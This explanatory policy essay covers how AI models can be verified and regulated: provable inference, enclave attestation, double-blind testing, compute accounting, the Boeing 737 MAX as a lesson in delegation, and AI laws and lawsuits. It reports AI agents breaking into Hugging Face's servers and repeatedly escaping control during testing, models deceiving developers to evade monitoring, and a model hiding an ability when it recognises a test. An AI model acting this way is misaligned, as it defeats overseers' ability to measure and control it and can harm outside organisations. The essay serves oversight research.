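Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handled about 110 tokens (pieces of words) per second on one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centres. Preparing the model took 39 minutes. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing the proofs took roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally.

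Progress has been fast. By Anthropic's account, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, compared with about nine seconds at FlashProve's rate. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model, but it has not published its code. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable describes its figures as alpha results.

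Few companies would do this much extra computing to prove every reply, but they could prove a sample. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time. Suppose a company answers a million requests, and a regulator then picks one in 1,000 at random and demands proofs. The regulator would almost certainly catch the company if it had used another model for 10,000 of the requests, but would have less than a 10% chance of catching it if it had done so for only 100. The regulator must also choose the sample after the company has replied, or the company could use the right model only when it expects a check.

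FlashProve cannot yet support such a scheme for ordinary services. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many conversations contain. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no randomness, whereas ordinary services usually use decimal arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers scored 192 replies generated with ordinary decimal arithmetic, and none matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. A looser setting tolerates some differences, but a reply from another source could also pass. To use the strict check, a company would have to sell the whole-number version, and evaluators would have to test that version too.

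Customers also need to get the fingerprint from someone they trust. If the company supplies it, they learn only that the company used the model it claims, and evaluators may never have tested that model. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its products, and it labels the published code an unmaintained research artifact.

A simpler method is to rerun the prompt on the same model and compare the replies. Whoever does this needs the weights, so outsiders have to trust that person. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on verifying AI development, reports that small differences in the order in which chips add numbers can also change a reply, but that researchers have built a prototype that deals with this.

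### Relying on a chip maker

Some processors can run a program in a secure enclave, an area with encrypted memory that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a record of the software it loaded. Someone can then check the signature remotely to learn what ran. This is called hardware attestation.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to connect a test result to a model. The company loads its encrypted model and the evaluator loads its encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring code. A public log stores the statement. Later, a customer's prompt goes to a second enclave, which starts only if the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log.

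Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same work cost $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. They expect that enclaves on GPUs could bring the overhead down to about five times.

The model's weights had to be rounded heavily to fit into the enclave. The rounded model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for a more precise version on a GPU. The scheme lets a company test a rounded model and sell the original, provided an enclave certifies that the rounded model was made from the original. That would make it unsuitable for testing dangerous abilities, since customers might get a more capable model than the one that passed.

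Checking an attestation takes far less computation than producing a FlashProve proof, but it requires trust in the company that made the chip and looks after its keys. Current enclaves give limited protection against skilled attackers with physical access, and a laboratory physically controls many of its own machines. Enclaves also generally cannot hold the largest models, whose weights take several terabytes. Companies have their own reasons to improve enclaves. Anthropic, for example, describes similar technology as a way to protect its weights from theft and its customers' data from exposure.

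### Testing without exchanging secrets

Evaluators want to hide their questions from the company, which wants to hide its model's weights from them. On 27 August, Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot that protected both by putting the questions and the model into an enclave together.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. The pilot was a real advance on a smaller, earlier trial, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, in which staff from Anthropic and the British institute used an open model as a stand-in. But Flash-Lite is one of Google's lighter models, and the enclaves ran on Google's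 own cloud, which an evaluator who distrusted Google might not accept.

Secrecy also puts the company at a disadvantage. If it can't read the questions or the replies, it can't point out that a question was ambiguous or that the evaluator marked a harmless answer as dangerous. It has to either trust the evaluator's scoring or agree with the evaluator on a third person who may look at a sample.

The same approach works for training data. In a project with OpenMined, EleutherAI let an evaluator measure how much harmful material a model's private training data contained. The evaluator first used mock data to learn how the real dataset was organised. Such a search cannot detect data that the owner leaves out.

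### Accounting for computing power

All of these methods apply to a model or dataset that the company has chosen to present. An auditor also needs to know that nothing important is missing, a difficulty Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Training a large model takes many chips, so one approach is to account for how a company has used its chips.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and over 90 days its verified records explain 97% of their working time. The other 3% equals 3,000 chips running for the whole period. That is probably too little to train a new frontier model, but more than enough to retrain an existing one so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. An auditor can use the records to estimate how large a secret project could be, but not to rule one out, and the records cover only the chips the auditor knows about. Someone could also carry a model out of the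 building on a USB stick, which requires no chips. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest paying employees who report hidden work.

The records themselves need checking, so researchers are developing cryptographic proofs of how much computation a training run used, and sensors that estimate what chips are doing from the power they draw. The sensors' readings are crude, so they reveal few trade secrets but make small jobs easier to hide. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that many of the methods discussed at the workshop are not ready for use at scale. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers what it calls a first, high-level design for a complete system. That design still needs criticism "on the drawing board" before anyone tests it with attacks in a laboratory.

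### Following one model from test to release

To combine these methods, a laboratory could give a regulator the fingerprint of a new model, and an evaluator could give the regulator the fingerprint of a secret cybersecurity test and its pass mark. The model would then take the test inside an enclave, which would sign the result. After release, the regulator would buy access like any other customer, send prompts, and demand proof that each reply came from the fingerprinted weights.

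| What goes wrong | Would the regulator detect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory submits a different model for the test | Yes | The fingerprints differ |
| The evaluator changes the pass mark after seeing the score | Yes | The test no longer matches its fingerprint |
| The laboratory retrains the model and sells the new version | Yes, if it checks an affected reply | The proof fails |
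| An intruder alters replies on the laboratory's servers | Yes, if it checks an affected reply | The proof fails |
| The laboratory loosens the filter around the model | No | The fingerprint covers only the weights |
| The laboratory tries ten models on similar tests and commits to the best behaved | No | The other nine left no record |
| The model recognises the test and hides an ability | No | The weights are the same in the test and in use |
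| Employees use a more dangerous model internally | No | The laboratory never committed to that model |

The laboratory could also commit to its filters, but companies change filters often, sometimes to stop a new attack, and each change would need a new fingerprint and perhaps a new test.

Even if nothing in the table went wrong, the regulator would know only that this model got this score on this test. An enclave could have certified each of METR's three conflicting time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol as the correct output of its scoring rules. Readers could not have learned from any signature which figure reflected the danger, or whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

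### Who checks the proof

Mathematicians and computer scientists have long argued over how much trust a proof can replace. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the hope that programmers would one day prove their software correct. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other and use the result, and find mistakes along the way. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about software, because those proofs are too long and dull. People also have to turn what they want from a program into a formal specification, and no proof can show that they did so correctly.

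Donald MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) tells the history of this dispute. One of its cases is VIPER, a microprocessor that British government researchers designed in the 1980s for uses where a fault could kill. Its promoters advertised a mathematical proof that the design was correct. Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed the chip, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that this claim misrepresented what the researchers had proved. Charter went out of business before a court could decide what counts as a proof.

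Software can now check proofs that nobody would want to read, which weakens the first objection of De Millo and his colleagues. Anthropic reported a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said rested on "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". The checking software can contain mistakes too, but there are ways to find them. Lean (2026), a widely used proof checker, depends on a small core program that several people have written their own versions of. If one version accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one has a bug.

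The objection about specifications still stands. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so any mathematician can see that the computer proved the right statement. FlashProve's security theorems are much harder to read. Anthropic wrote them in Lean but does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and the code that runs all describe the same system, so people have to compare them by hand. The fast checking program has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with the slower Lean version on every test.

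Another company, Succinct, used Claude to turn thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments into Lean. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the result as strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for thorough peer review. Anthropic also used Claude to help optimise FlashProve. A regulator that wanted to rely on FlashProve would need cryptographers, preferably from outside Anthropic, to read its specification.

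## What regulators can add, and how they depend on company experts

An outside evaluator works at a laboratory by invitation, and a cryptographic proof covers only the model that the company submits. A regulator with the right powers doesn't need the company's consent. It can demand records the company would rather withhold, fine the company for misleading it, and order the company to withdraw a model. Elected legislators have told the regulator what to protect, which gives it a mandate that evaluators such as METR and Apollo lack. A company or citizen who thinks the regulator made a mistake can usually ask a court to review the decision.

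These powers won't help her understand what she finds. She could have every file on a training run and still not know which ones matter. Aviation regulators have faced the same difficulty for decades.

### Assessing the people who built the aircraft

Before airlines can fly a new type of airliner in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify its design. The sociologist John Downer found in *Trust and Technology* (2010) that the FAA delegates much of this work to the manufacturers. Some of their engineers approve tests and calculations on the FAA's behalf while remaining on the company payroll.

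Downer gave a more basic reason for this arrangement than the small budgets or cosy relationships that critics often blame. A rule may require an engine to survive swallowing a bird, but someone has to judge whether a test with one kind of bird at one speed represents what the engine will meet in service. Engineers learn to make such judgements by building and testing engines, and they can't put everything they know into a report. An official who has only the report can't fully repeat the judgement, however able she is. But she can find out whether the engineers are competent and honest, so the FAA assesses the engineers and relies on them to assess the aircraft.

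Airliners have become extremely safe under this system, but not only because of delegation. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and investigators have studied decades of crashes to find out what the engineers missed. AI regulators would have to rely on company experts without a similar history of investigated failures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and could push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

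About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that acted for the FAA, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to this unit. The delegated work included the safety assessment that covered MCAS, an automated flight-control system.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds, where MCAS could move the tail about four times as far and relied on a single sensor of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. Boeing told some FAA officials about the change. But in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had concealed it from the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots needed. Airline pilots' manuals and training then left MCAS out. A jury later acquitted the only technical pilot charged.

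Boeing had a strong interest in keeping the training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Congressional investigators also found that several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and did not report it to the agency. Such a delay could have been catastrophic in flight.

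The FAA had relied on people who did not tell it what they knew. In December 2020 Congress responded with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and lets the FAA approve each employee who acts on the agency's behalf. The law also penalises managers who pressure those employees. FAA staff must now review the assumptions behind a new safety-critical feature before the agency delegates work on it. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing employees who raised concerns could still suffer retaliation.

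An AI regulator could copy most of these changes. If testers had to report serious doubts directly to the government, the regulator would learn of those doubts even if executives left them out of a briefing. Tracking design changes would be harder, because an airliner's design is largely settled when the FAA certifies it, while a laboratory can change a model's tools and filters every week.

China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. When several regulators have their own powers, the others can correct one that has come to trust a company too much. This is a reason to be wary of giving any single authority the only say over frontier AI.

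### What the current rules require

Under most AI rules, the developer examines its own models and reports what it finds. The table shows who examines the models under the main laws and proposals, and the status of each in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who examines what | What others can see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer assesses the large-scale risks of its most capable models | The European Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
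| EU code of practice | The developer and, with some exceptions, independent evaluators | The Commission's AI Office receives a report on each model | Published July 2025; a voluntary way to comply with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, under a safety framework it writes | The public sees the framework and release reports; a state office receives summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
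| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, on broadly similar lines | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 813 | Private bodies approved by the state would certify developers | The certifying body would decide what it needs | Bill introduced in 2025 |
| California's AB 1405 | No new examination, but AI auditors would have to enrol with the state | The public could see who had enrolled | Bill introduced in 2025 |
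| White House Accord | An internal team and an external auditor | The company and its auditor settle the terms | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |

Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier safety, with SB 315. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make companies publish safety protocols and protect employees who disclose problems, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

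The EU Act comes closest to supplying everything a voluntary evaluator lacks. The Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But the Commission still has to find people who can test a frontier model, and any outside experts it appoints will come from the same small group that the companies use.

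The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone may meet neither description. But the Act also covers models before release, through the summaries of risks from internal use, and OpenAI's agents caused the damage during internal training and testing.

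Under the one-page Accord, six companies agreed to put controls on their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an external auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). A company that misses these dates breaks no law, and each company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat once did.

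Legislators also have to decide whom a law covers, and many have based this on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses large-scale risks, while several American proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training computation is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a Californian bill from the same year. Companies could also arrange their training to stay under a threshold, because it is unclear whether the computation used for failed runs or for generating training data should count.

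Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing. The regulator could then examine the whole company, including how it guards its research secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. This fits Brundage and colleagues' warning that an auditor can judge one model correctly and still misjudge the company. A spending threshold could miss a small company that makes a cheap breakthrough, but it is much easier to check.

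Congress may still override some of the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so the bill may change again.

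### Secret and published government tests

Governments can also test models themselves. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a framework for reviewing frontier models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. In August the White House announced that the framework was finished but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

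The review framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system. Small developers can't prepare for a review without knowing its criteria, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out.

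Formally, the review is voluntary, and the order states that it is not intended to create a licence. But De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI governance, suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that laboratories probably comply because resisting would be worse for them. The government had shown its power that summer, when an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

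De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to examine models with strong cyber skills before release, but she objects to the lack of rules for doing so. She wants the government to state which models it reviews, how long a review can last, who gets early access to a restricted model, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. Officials could state all this without revealing their tests. For decades, the US government has published the encryption key length that triggers export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified.

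The UK AI Security Institute has worked more openly. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both. They reported that they had tested Sonnet's biology, cyber and programming skills and had got past its safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, and they cautioned that the findings were preliminary. The reports show that governments can publish useful results from testing an unreleased model without giving attackers instructions.

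The institute depends on companies' cooperation and cannot stop a release, so the British government has published evidence it has no power to act on. Conner asks whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose the chance to check American models before launch.

The American centre that took part in the 2024 tests still tests frontier models, but days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

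A secret review can still make releases safer. Officials may know from intelligence how foreign hackers work, and they do not share in a developer's revenue. But the reviewers' approval, like an evaluator's second opinion, is good evidence of safety only if they would probably have stopped an unsafe model.

Outsiders can't tell whether it would have done so, if the government publishes neither its standards nor its results. A company could still advertise that its model had completed the review, and that would reassure many customers. For now, the American review adds little legitimacy, whatever it does for safety. De Mooy proposes publishing annual figures on how many models the government has reviewed and restricted, which would help. Members of Congress could also examine individual cases in private, much as Lazar suggests for military secrets.

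### How much discretion officials should have

Some people would leave most safety decisions to the companies. Laboratories develop models so fast that a rule can be out of date before it takes effect, as o1-mini showed. Most of the specialists work for the companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government. Officials also make mistakes, which affect far more people than the developer. When the government shut down Anthropic's models, customers lost a critical supplier without warning and didn't know what would bring it back.

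If fixed rules go out of date quickly, somebody has to judge new cases as they arise, but that person need not work for the company. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for supervision, in which officials have the power to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. Bank supervisors, for example, can ask about a risk that no rule covers and press a bank to deal with it before anything goes wrong.

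The article concedes that supervisors have real power, sometimes with little oversight. It therefore recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. It concludes that supervising frontier AI developers meets these conditions.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so assigning 20 specialists to each would take only 100 to 200 people. But those people could earn far more at a laboratory, and some would expect to work at one later. Congress could pay them well and make them wait before joining a company they had supervised, although a long wait would put off good candidates. Not all of them would need to know how to build a frontier model, because what Collins and Evans call interactional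 expertise would be enough for much of the work.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, made a stronger proposal. Governments would begin by requiring notice of large training runs and a risk assessment for each. They might later also require approval before training or release, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Approval before training would cover risks that arise before release, which a review in the last 30 days would catch too late. But the regulator would have to judge a model that did not yet exist, mostly from the company's own forecasts.

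The choice between company discretion and supervision depends largely on which mistakes are easier to undo. If officials wrongly delay a model, they can allow its release a month later, though hospitals and security teams lose a month of its help. A company can often withdraw a model it wrongly released, but not if it has published the weights, and withdrawal doesn't undo serious damage the model has already done. The case for letting an official delay a release is therefore strong for risks of mass death and much weaker for ordinary faults, which courts and customers can deal with afterwards.

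That official should have to give written reasons, and her order should lapse after a fixed time unless someone independent accepts her reasons for extending it. Without such limits, the government's unexplained judgement would replace the company's.

Even good supervisors may come to see things as the company does. Downer's study suggests that this can happen without bribery or laziness, because officials who rely on engineers' judgement have to trust the engineers. Moving supervisors between companies would help them notice when one laboratory treats something as normal that the others would not accept.

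### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

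If the state wins on that claim, a company could face penalties for misleading statements about safety even where no law required those statements. That would make safety frameworks more reliable, but it would also give companies a reason to reduce their commitments, as Anthropic had already done without being sued.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has a point about the other laboratories, since Anthropic's models also entered real organisations' systems. In September, Bonta said his office was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's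 *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If Bonta doesn't sue Anthropic, he should explain how its conduct differs.

The suit shows both the value and the limits of the power to compel evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Bonta can ask a judge to order the company to produce more, whereas an evaluator who received the same answer could only complain or leave.

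The figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count, and the cases were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out. Laboratories may also count cases differently. In October three federal agencies published a voluntary definition that separates incidents from near-misses. In an incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls (National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). If every developer used this definition, outsiders could compare developers' figures more fairly.

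California is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, they would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

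The nuisance claim would require the court to make a value judgment. California argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social benefit, so a judge may have to decide how much risk to strangers AI research can justify. Legislators could have set that limit before an accident happened, and with more public debate.

The state also has a financial interest in the outcome. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which is some evidence of his independence, but other officials may hesitate to restrict companies that help pay for public services.

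No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal records such as the emails in which two employees warned executives about monitoring. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". To prove that, he will need experts to testify about what a competent laboratory would have expected, and many of the best qualified work for OpenAI or its competitors.
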